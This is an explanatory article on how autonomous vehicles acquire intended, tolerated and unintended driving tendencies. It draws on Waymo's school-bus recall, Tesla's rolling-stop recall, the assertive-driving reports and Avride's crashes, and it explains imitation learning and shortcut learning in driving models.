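# Unintended behaviour in autonomous vehicles: how it differs from what designers intend, how it is traced and who answers for it

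## What is the difference between a bias the designers chose and one they did not?

An autonomous vehicle is a vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving, at least within set conditions. The system is the hardware and software that perceive the road, predict what others will do, plan a path and follow it. The best-known examples in 2026 are robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a large fleet of them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver.

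Every autonomous vehicle has tendencies, such as merging firmly or timidly, braking early or late, and leaving more room beside some things than beside others. Engineers chose some of these tendencies. Others came, without anyone choosing them, from the recordings the system learned from, how it was scored in training, its sensors, or interactions between its parts. An engineer may first learn of one from a crash report. A company can change a tendency it chose by changing the requirement behind it, but it has to discover and trace one it did not choose. Courts and moral philosophers also often treat what a person meant to do differently from what a person failed to notice.

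### How a car drives itself

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the sequence of stages into which engineers have traditionally split driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and the software compares the data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path, and control turns the path into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes.

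Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the vehicle, beside a row of parked cars. The perception stage detects a bicycle 20 metres away, moving at 5 metres per second. The prediction stage estimates a one-in-five chance that the rider will swing out around a parked van. The planning stage chooses a path that leaves a certain gap, and the control stage carries it out. A tendency to pass cyclists too closely could start at any of these stages, and a bystander would see the same behaviour in each case.

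In older systems, engineers wrote much of the vehicle's behaviour by hand as rules, such as yielding when a pedestrian is within a set distance of the crossing. Anyone with access to the code can read such a rule and ask who wrote it. But vehicles encounter an effectively unlimited number of situations, and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones. With a learned model, engineers train a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on many examples of driving. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the output comes close to a target. If the car leaves a metre and a half of space, it does so because of these numbers, and no line of code specifies the distance. The engineers chose the examples, the target and the structure of the network, but not each resulting behaviour.

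End-to-end systems take this furthest. A single network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration, and training adjusts all of it at once. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one such network. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit large models of this type with responding sensibly to roadworks, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour without being explicitly programmed to. Behaviour that nobody programmed can be a fault, but it is also a large part of the reason for building these systems.

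According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Wayve and Waabi are also building end-to-end systems, while Waymo argues that such a system alone cannot meet its safety standard. Axios points out that this argument suits a company with a long head start. Waymo's software is mostly learned as well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower one, trained on images and text, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate layer of software checks the path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stresses how similar the slower component is to what Tesla and Wayve describe.

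SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicles into six levels by how much a human still has to do, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 2, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version that private owners use, can drive an entire trip but is still Level 2, so it is a supervised system and not an autonomous vehicle. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must respond when the system issues an alert for help. Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4, where the car must bring itself to a safe stop if it cannot go on. Supervision matters for unintended behaviour because an attentive human corrects a bad tendency before anyone has measured it. Waymo similarly argues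 for driverless miles because they bring out situations that humans might "unconsciously smooth over".

A Level 4 car can operate without a driver only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it to drive in. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rule *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires a manufacturer applying for a permit to name this domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

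Cars also receive remote assistance, in which a person in an office advises the car while it keeps driving itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants answer specific questions from the driving system, which can use or reject the advice, and do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. California DMV's draft *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time.

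Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped Waymo car. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much of a fleet's behaviour comes from the software alone. The same report cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

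### Bias as deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" to mean deviation from a standard, an older and more neutral sense than the everyday one, which implies criticism. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and for a machine it may also be the designer's own specification. Calling a car biased therefore makes sense only if the standard is specified. On a motorway with a limit of 100 kilometres per hour, where most traffic runs at 110, a car that holds 100 is unbiased by the legal standard but biased by the statistical one.

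UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved rules requiring automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver. A car that obeyed every traffic sign could still fail this standard if it stopped dead whenever a scene confused it. The rules are not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gives the countries concerned six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

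The clearest example in Danks and London is a car that its makers intend for the whole United States but train only in Pittsburgh. Even if the learning procedure is neutral, the car will pick up the customs of one city. The paper names no custom, but an obvious candidate is the "Pittsburgh left", in which drivers let the first oncoming car turn left across them as the light goes green. A car that expects this courtesy has no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but the same software and behaviour are biased relative to driving across the country and could cause a crash in Phoenix.

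Danks and London then trace biases to five sources. Training data is the one at work in Pittsburgh.

Algorithmic focus concerns which information a system uses. Suppose a prediction model uses the neighbourhood to estimate whether people will step into the road, so the car slows down more in one district than in another. The neighbourhood may well improve the forecast, but many people would object to a car that drives less cautiously around pedestrians because of where they live. If the engineers withhold the location, they remove a moral bias but may create a statistical one, because the model no longer uses relevant information. It may be impossible to build a model that avoids both biases.

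Processing bias comes from the algorithm itself. For example, perception software might average a pedestrian's measured speed over the last half second because single measurements fluctuate. The average is steadier, but it is wrong whenever the speed changes. A quarter of a second after a child goes from standing still to running at 3 metres per second, the average is only 1.5 metres per second. The engineer accepts this systematic error to make the estimates vary less, a choice statisticians call the bias-variance tradeoff.

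The fourth source of bias is transfer to a new context. Danks and London's example is the American car in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. A milder version has appeared on real roads with Tesla's supervised system, which the company adapted for Australia and New Zealand. Nebot and Berrio Perez list inconsistent early lane selection before turns among its reported weaknesses, particularly in countries that drive on the left. Whether a bias comes from transfer or from training data depends on where the makers intended the car to drive. If they meant the American car for the whole world from the start, the American recordings were a poor sample of the driving it was meant to do. The operational design domain therefore has a second use, as a record of the intended driving conditions against which to judge the training data.

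The last kind of bias is interpretation bias, a mismatch between what one part of a system produces and how the next part, or a human user, interprets it. For example, the perception system might label a shape a pedestrian and give it a score of 0.9. The planning engineers assume that nine in ten such shapes are pedestrians and set the braking accordingly. If the score only measures how closely the shape resembles the pedestrians in the training images, their assumption may hold at noon and fail at dusk. The car then brakes wrongly even though each team built what it intended to build.

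Danks and London suggest that many, perhaps most, processing biases are chosen deliberately, often to offset some other bias. Engineers who know that their recordings contain too few cyclists can give the rare examples more weight. They can also add a module that overrides the learned output whenever it would break a rule, which improves the system by biasing it away from what learning alone would have produced. Sometimes people disagree about the standard used to judge bias, and engineering cannot settle that disagreement. For example, someone who thinks that all lives on the road count equally would consider a car that puts its passengers' safety first morally biased, while someone who thinks that a car should give its passengers special care would not.

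### Intended, tolerated and unintended

An investigator can use the five sources to work out where a bias entered, but not whether anyone chose it. The designers might have chosen the speed average in the earlier example knowing that it lagged, or it might have been a default setting in borrowed code that nobody examined. Finding out which takes a different kind of evidence, mostly documents.

An intended bias is a tendency that someone chose. Evidence of that choice is a requirement, a setting or a recorded decision that specifies the behaviour itself. A general goal such as "drive smoothly" is not enough, because it fits many behaviours that the person who set it never imagined.

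A tolerated side effect is a tendency that nobody wanted but that the developer knew about and accepted. Test results, complaints or internal messages can prove this if they describe the tendency and date from before the decision to release the software or leave it unchanged.

An unintended bias is one that nobody chose or knew of. Some writers call such biases innate, but retraining or a new sensor may remove them. They are the hardest to prove, because the evidence is partly a lack of documents about the behaviour, which may only mean that the company keeps poor records. The case is much stronger when someone can also show the mechanism, for example by changing the training data and watching the behaviour disappear.

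These classes describe what people knew at a given time, so a bias can move between them without any change in the car's behaviour. If a tendency surprises everyone in March, but by June the company has understood it and left it alone, it has become a tolerated bias. Classification is harder in large organisations, where a test driver may have noticed something that no manager heard about. It is then debatable whether "the developer" knew.

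A car might pass lorries with a gap of 1.5 metres and bicycles with a gap of 1 metre. Measuring the gaps would not show whether the designers chose the difference. If a requirement lists those figures because the engineers worried about gusts of wind beside tall vehicles, the difference is intended. Perhaps the team asked only for plenty of room beside lorries, road tests showed that in narrow streets this left less room for cyclists on the other side, and a manager signed a note calling that acceptable. The smaller gap is then a tolerated side effect. But if nobody specified a gap, the network learned from human drivers who keep away from lorries and pass close to bicycles, and no one ever compared the two distances, the bias is unintended.

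Some biases are probably partly intended and partly not. Suppose the requirement asks for 1.5 metres beside lorries and 1.2 beside bicycles, but the perception software misses the ends of the handlebars and so places the edge of each bicycle 20 centimetres too far in. The car then leaves bicycles only 1 metre, half a metre less than it leaves lorries. The designers intended 30 centimetres of that difference, and the perception error adds the other 20. An intended bias can still be unlawful or unwise. If the local law requires 1.5 metres for cyclists, the car is half a metre short, and the designers intended 30 centimetres of that shortfall.

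### What designers can know in advance

Designers of self-driving cars build a system that will later meet situations they can only partly foresee, and they can only partly foresee how it will respond. Héder (2020) calls this the design-time knowledge gap and argues that no designer is ever in a position to decide ahead of time whom the car should hit. Public debate often pictures designers making that decision. The Moral Machine, an online survey by the MIT Media Lab, has collected more than 40 million answers to questions of this form, each a choice between two crashes with known victims.

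Part of the gap comes from the world outside the car. A pedestrian in its path may jump left, jump right or freeze, and may jump to the side the car has swerved towards. Héder puts more emphasis on the car itself, and two of his examples do not involve machine learning. In the first, a thought experiment, a manufacturer tests a bright yellow car and then sells an identical one in pale grey. The grey car has more accidents in streets full of pedestrians because people notice it later. The engineers who wrote the driving software never regarded paint as part of their design, but it changed how safely the whole system performed. Nobody can list in advance every physical detail that might matter in the same way.

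His other example is heat. Computer chips slow down when they get hot, to prevent damage. A careful designer guarantees a minimum amount of computing, so that the car always has an answer in time, and lets the computer do extra work when it is cool enough. That work may classify a distant object better or locate the car more exactly. The car may therefore perceive the same scene slightly better on a cold morning than on a hot afternoon, although no engineer chose that difference.

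Both examples rest on an argument about the layers of a self-driving car. The driving program runs on an operating system, the operating system runs on chips, and the chips sit in a moving body. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will stay within certain limits, but the proof assumes that the layers underneath are working, and the program has no infallible way to check them. The program's decisions also expose the hardware to heat, rain or vibration that may degrade it. Héder concludes that many of these obstacles are intrinsic to the design of autonomous systems and cannot be overcome.

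This is convincing about prediction, since nobody can say in advance exactly what a large learned model will do in every street. But it goes too far about control, because a designer can rule out an action without predicting which action the car will take. Waymo describes its checking layer as a hard backstop that tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a design by NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz that runs an end-to-end model beside a conventional rule-based system and switches to the rules when confidence in the model drops. Confining the car to an operational design domain works on the same principle, because keeping it off motorways, for example, prevents it from misbehaving there. All three measures are intended biases meant to limit unintended ones.

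But the containment is incomplete, partly for the reasons Héder gives. Waymo's checking layer is itself built with AI, so it is partly opaque too. It also seems to depend on the system it checks, since Waymo writes that the main model supplies the lists of objects and road features that make the checks possible, along with signals for validating the path. If the model has missed an object, a check against its list may miss it too. Even a one-line rule can fail in practice, and Waymo has had to recall its software because cars passed stopped school buses.

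A backstop also does not catch behaviour that stays inside the limits. If the minimum gap beside a bicycle is 90 centimetres, the imaginary car that leaves 1 metre for cyclists and 1.5 for lorries passes every check on every trip, even if nobody chose or noticed the difference. For such cases, Héder advises putting the system among people and watching what it does, since design alone cannot settle how it will behave.

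## What do the two kinds look like on real roads?

In autumn 2025 Waymo found that its cars were driving past stopped school buses more often than before, and its engineers traced the increase to a software release. Nobody chose this tendency, and it is unusually well documented because Waymo had to report the cause to a regulator. Tesla had filed the same kind of report in early 2022, but about a tendency its engineers had specified to a tenth of a mile per hour. Many other behaviours are harder to classify, especially the pushier driving that passengers and regulators have noticed in robotaxis since 2025.

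### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Every state then requires cars going in either direction on a two-lane road without a median to stop, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street facing the right side of a school bus that was letting students off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the car's movements in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car stopped, then turned briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front of it, and drove off along its far side. On the way it passed near the students and then went past the extended stop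 arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to announce a safety recall. A recall is a formal notice and remedy of a safety defect, and for driving software the remedy is often an over-the-air update.

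The explanation involves two parts of the software. Waymo had long ago designed its system to move a car on if it was holding up what the company calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble of this kind before the software release of 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car forward, past the flashing lights.

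The filing gives no details of the new prediction method, but an example shows how such a change could have this effect. Suppose the old software predicted that a bus with flashing lights would stay where it was for the next ten seconds, while the new software predicts that it will pull out. A car waiting just ahead of the bus would be an obstacle only under the new prediction, which would make the rule about priority vehicles apply. The engineers who wrote that rule and those who improved the predictions could each have done what they meant to do. Danks and London call such a mismatch between two parts of a system "interpretation bias".

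Waymo installed the August release across most of its fleet in mid-September. Its first known event of this type also dates from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded back. The car in NHTSA's account stopped completely, so these may be two separate events on the same day. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November.

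On 2 December a more senior board at Waymo reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a recall. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

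Since the corrective update, the system is supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, even if the system's own vehicle is in another vehicle's way.

There is good evidence that nobody chose the original behaviour. Waymo named a mechanism, and the timing fits, since the rule about priority vehicles was older and the increase followed one particular release. But Waymo is the only source for the mechanism, and the August release probably does not explain every case. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), the city's schools had reported six incidents since May, and a change made in August cannot have caused any that happened earlier. Waymo's engineers were also investigating an increase, which suggests that some cars had passed buses before the release. The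 new predictions may therefore explain why an existing problem became more frequent.

The classification also changed during the autumn. In September the behaviour was unintended. By 30 October at the latest, Waymo understood it but kept carrying passengers while it tested and installed the correction, so for about two weeks the behaviour was a tolerated side effect. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, three days before the installation was complete.

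### What happened after the correction

By late November, Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter to Waymo, which describes a car that drove by moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses run, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* quotes the district's police chief, who said that the company disagreed with the district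 about the risk and had "respectfully declined to stop operating".

The passes continued after the update. On the morning of 19 December, a bus camera filmed a Waymo car that slowed but didn't stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach the bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* put the district's total by then at 22 or more, with children visible in seven of the videos. By late January 2026 the district had counted 23, according to Blad. Waymo told The Independent that its performance had improved materially and that it had met the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was also checking how well its cars recognise the buses' signals. A failure to recognise them would be a perception problem, separate from the one in the recall.

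On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside passed a stopped school bus in Austin for yet another reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. Shortly before eight in the morning, the bus stopped on a wide street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars driven by people then went past the bus in the lane beside the Waymo.

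The Waymo car's software asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus in the meantime. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, with a human driver close behind. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The car had stopped correctly, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it left because it was blocking the bus. A human assistant gave a wrong answer and the system used it. One such mistake doesn't establish a tendency, but there would be evidence of one if assistants often misread flashing lights on their screens, or if the system regularly accepted answers that conflicted with its own sensor data. Waymo says its system can reject advice, so it matters what the cameras had detected and why the system followed the answer instead.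 The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA also aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to its notice, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

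The correction may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. The fault in the recall was on the road for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the new query. Cars could have passed buses much less often than before and still have produced most of the incidents over that year. The later cases do show that the August release was not the only cause, because a wrong answer from Michigan also led to illegal passing, in a way that Waymo's correction did not address.

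Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and Waymo receives a citation only if someone records the car and reports it.

Waymo also defends its cars more broadly by comparing them with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that none of the incidents had led to a collision. He also claimed that the cars do better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* includes his figure of more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin alone. Blad cites an estimated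 national total of 42 million. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January are examples of such violations.

But these totals don't show whether Waymo cars or human drivers do better, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would use the share of each group's encounters with stopped buses that end in a violation. Bus cameras already record violations by both groups, but the number of encounters is missing.

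The two sides also use different standards. Waymo measures its cars against human drivers, and a fleet that occasionally passes buses could be doing well by that measure. The district applies the law, under which each pass is a violation even if many people do the same. After the update, the district asked again for a pause during school hours and said it was exploring legal action. By then Waymo knew that some of its cars were still passing buses, and by keeping them running at those hours it accepted some risk of more passes, whatever their cause.

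### Tesla's rolling stop

Many drivers roll through stop signs at walking pace when the junction is empty. In October 2020 Tesla built this behaviour into Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of its supervised system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted on 27 January 2022, describes the function in detail.

The car could roll through only at an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has a stop sign, and only if the owner had enabled the function in the settings. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) with a sufficiently clear view, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The system also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If all these conditions were met, the car went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 miles per hour. Otherwise,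 it made a full stop.

This list shows that the behaviour was deliberate. Tesla chose the figure of 5.6 miles per hour, limited the function to slow roads and gave owners a setting to turn it on. Tesla described this design in the section of the form for the cause of the defect, while Waymo used the equivalent section of its filing to describe how two features had combined unexpectedly.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function in 53,822 vehicles through an over-the-air update. Engineers didn't have to trace the cause, because Tesla had known for 15 months what the cars were doing. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. According to Claims Journal (2022), its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that there had been "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear. According to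 the filing, however, entering such a junction without a complete stop may raise the risk of a collision.

Even this deliberate behaviour could produce results that nobody wanted. The conditions for rolling through a junction depended on what the system detected, and the cameras might not always detect a person standing at the kerb. If the software missed a pedestrian, the car could roll through a junction where Tesla had meant it to stop. That failure to stop would be unintended, even though Tesla had deliberately designed the car to roll through empty junctions.

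### When assertive driving is hard to classify

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for waiting too long. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that they had started to drive more like people. At crosswalks, the cars would begin to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Human drivers often do this, though it is technically against the rules.

By December the change was more obvious. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two Waymo cars zigzagging between lanes in a San Francisco tunnel, and another changing lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. A resident had heard from a friend about a rolling stop, known locally as a "California stop".

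Some of this was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers should not cross the line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so a person stuck behind the truck will usually cross to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

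Ludwick's statement is good evidence that Waymo intended its cars to cross the line behind a stopped truck, because it describes both the behaviour and the reason for it. It is much weaker evidence about the U-turn or the missing signal, because "confidently assertive" is a general goal that specifies neither. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, so if the report of a California stop is accurate, the car did not behave as designed. In that case, either nobody at Waymo had noticed the behaviour, or somebody had noticed it and let it continue.

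The rolling start at the crosswalk could belong to any of the three classes, depending on whether Waymo specified it, noticed it in testing and accepted it, or never measured it.

Assertive driving and the school bus incidents became news at about the same time, and Wilkins mentions them together. Assertive driving may have caused the incidents, but without internal records this is only a plausible guess. In the videos of the six Atlanta incidents, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, a Waymo crosses a double yellow line at least three times, the same manoeuvre that Ludwick described for delivery trucks. The rule about priority vehicles and the push for assertiveness were also both meant to keep the cars out of other people's way. However, in its filing, Waymo attributes the incidents to the new predictions and mentions no change in assertiveness.

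The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has faced the same difficulty with Avride, which is owned by the technology company Nebius and provides cars for Uber's ride-hailing service in Dallas. Avride's cars drive themselves, but an operator sits in the driver's seat and can take over. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In videos of the crashes, the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) mentions a car that merged into a van while avoiding a truck, and another that hit a dumpster. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) concludes that the crashes may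 indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

Suppose a robotaxi moves into the next lane when the car behind it there is only 6 metres away. Its engineers may have chosen this assertiveness by setting the minimum gap at 6 metres, because a car that waits for 10 may never get to change lanes in heavy traffic. Or they may have set the minimum at 10 metres and the software misjudged the gap as 10, which would be an unintended lack of competence. A video from the pavement would look the same in both cases, but investigators could tell them apart by checking the setting and the recorded distance estimate.

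Many learned systems have no such setting, so the best evidence of intent is what the company measured and approved. If engineers saw that the gap had shrunk from 10 metres in the old version to 6 in the new one, and released the new version because it got through traffic faster, they chose the smaller gap. If they measured only journey times and crashes, the gap may have shrunk without their noticing. Documents from before the release are better evidence than later statements, because a company has reason to say it intended the driving if customers like it, and to call it a software problem if the police don't.

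Avride's explanation points towards poor competence. According to CarComplaints' *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, the company first replied that a trained operator was on board in every incident, that speeds were mostly low, and that other road users set off many of the events. On 19 August 2026 it recalled the software in 223 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which means that the system made wrong sideways movements while rating its choices as reliable. The filing is vague about why, but it states that these movements could come with too little warning for the operator to prevent a crash. Jones found only one report in which an operator had tried to intervene.

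The dates make it less certain that the behaviour remained unintended. Avride's safety team formally identified the problem on 13 August, but the updates that solved it, by limiting sideways movements and blocking lane changes when a conflict was likely, date from between 5 January and 26 March. The investigation covers incidents from December 2025 to April 2026 (21 by Avride's count). If engineers wrote the January update because they had seen cars cutting in on other traffic, someone at Avride knew of the tendency before some of these crashes happened. If they wrote it as a general improvement, perhaps nobody had recognised the pattern. The work orders behind the three updates, and the near-miss records Avride reviewed in the summer, could show which it was.

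### The cases by class

The table classifies each behaviour by what its developer is known to have chosen or been aware of at the time. It omits the wrong answer of 12 January, which is so far a single human mistake.

| Behaviour | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stop, 2020 to 2022 | Intended | Speeds, conditions and an owner's setting in Tesla's filing with NHTSA |
| Waymo cars crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck | Intended | A Waymo director's description and reasons, in Bindley |
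| Waymo cars driving on past school buses, September to October 2025 | Unintended | A named mechanism and a start after one release, in Waymo's filing with NHTSA |
| The same behaviour until 17 November 2025 | Tolerated while Waymo installed the correction | Dates of the discovery and the update in the same filing |
| Passes after the correction | Risk tolerated, causes unsettled | The district's request for a pause and Waymo's refusal, in CBS News |
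| Waymo cars rolling forward early at crosswalks | Unclear | A general aim of assertiveness, but no published requirement or test result |
| Avride's unsafe lane changes | Probably unintended at first, possibly tolerated later | The stated cause and the dates of the updates in Avride's filing with NHTSA |

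## How does a driving system acquire tendencies that nobody chose?

Waymo could trace its school bus problem because its engineers had the software, the driving logs and the history of every release. Outsiders rarely see any of these for a commercial car, so most public knowledge of how unintended biases arise comes from research models in simulators. There, an experimenter can move a traffic cone, rerun the scene and see what the car does differently.

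### Copying human drivers

Companies commonly train end-to-end models in two phases, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The first is imitation learning. A fleet records people driving, the model predicts from the camera images how each person steered and used the pedals, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match. The second is reinforcement learning. The model drives, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for results such as wide safety margins and smooth braking. Training makes the behaviour that led to the most reward more likely.

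Imitation learning trains a model to match human driving, whether or not that driving is good. If most drivers in the recordings drift towards the inside of a bend, the model matches them better by drifting too, so the car acquires the habit. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit imitation learning with making cars feel natural to ride in, but they also expect it to reproduce "human-style biases". Developers try to start from recordings of good driving, but they can only leave out the bad habits they recognise.

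When Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2023, he said that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or leaving room for cyclists. According to InsideEVs, the software trained on videos from Tesla's cars and mimicked human drivers. Tesla had once specified rolling stops, but a model that imitates people who roll through stop signs could acquire the habit without anyone specifying it, unless engineers filtered the recordings or corrected the habit later.

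It is hard for outsiders to confirm that a commercial self-driving car has copied a habit from human drivers. In December 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 332 vehicles. According to its NHTSA filing, one car made a wide right turn on 26 August, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases of cars crossing a lane line unnecessarily. The company called such manoeuvres "common for human drivers" but below its own standards, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to recall 332 US vehicles over software error*. Copied habits would look like this, but so could behaviour with other causes. TechCrunch gives the example of a Zoox car that stops in a crosswalk at a red light to avoid blocking the intersection, which a planner with a rule against blocking intersections could do without any human example.

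Copying can also turn a safe habit into a dangerous one. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a small model to imitate a rule-based program that drives well in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The program passes very close to obstacles without touching them. The model copied these paths with small errors, and because the paths left so little room, the car sometimes scraped the obstacle, most often by returning to its lane too early.

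The recordings also give a model few examples of getting out of trouble, because good drivers rarely get into it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes human demonstrations as a fixed and narrow set of experience. A small steering error can put the car half a metre from where anyone in the recordings drove. The model's predictions are less reliable there, so the next error tends to be larger. PlanT 2.0 learned only from successful drives, and after a collision its car often kept accelerating and hit something else.

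### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that a learned model relies on because it worked in training, though it is not what matters for safe driving. Shortcuts arise when two things nearly always occur together in the training data. A model can then predict equally well from either, so training does not favour the one that matters. The model's reliance on the shortcut becomes apparent only when one occurs without the other on the road.

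By the early 2020s, models trained by imitation were completing long routes in the CARLA simulator, even though their steering errors should have built up until they left the road. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced this to how the simulator described the route. CARLA gave each car a series of points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The researchers trained one version of the TransFuser model with these points and another with only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". Averaged over three training runs per version, each tested three times, the cars completed 84% of the route with the points and 56% without them.

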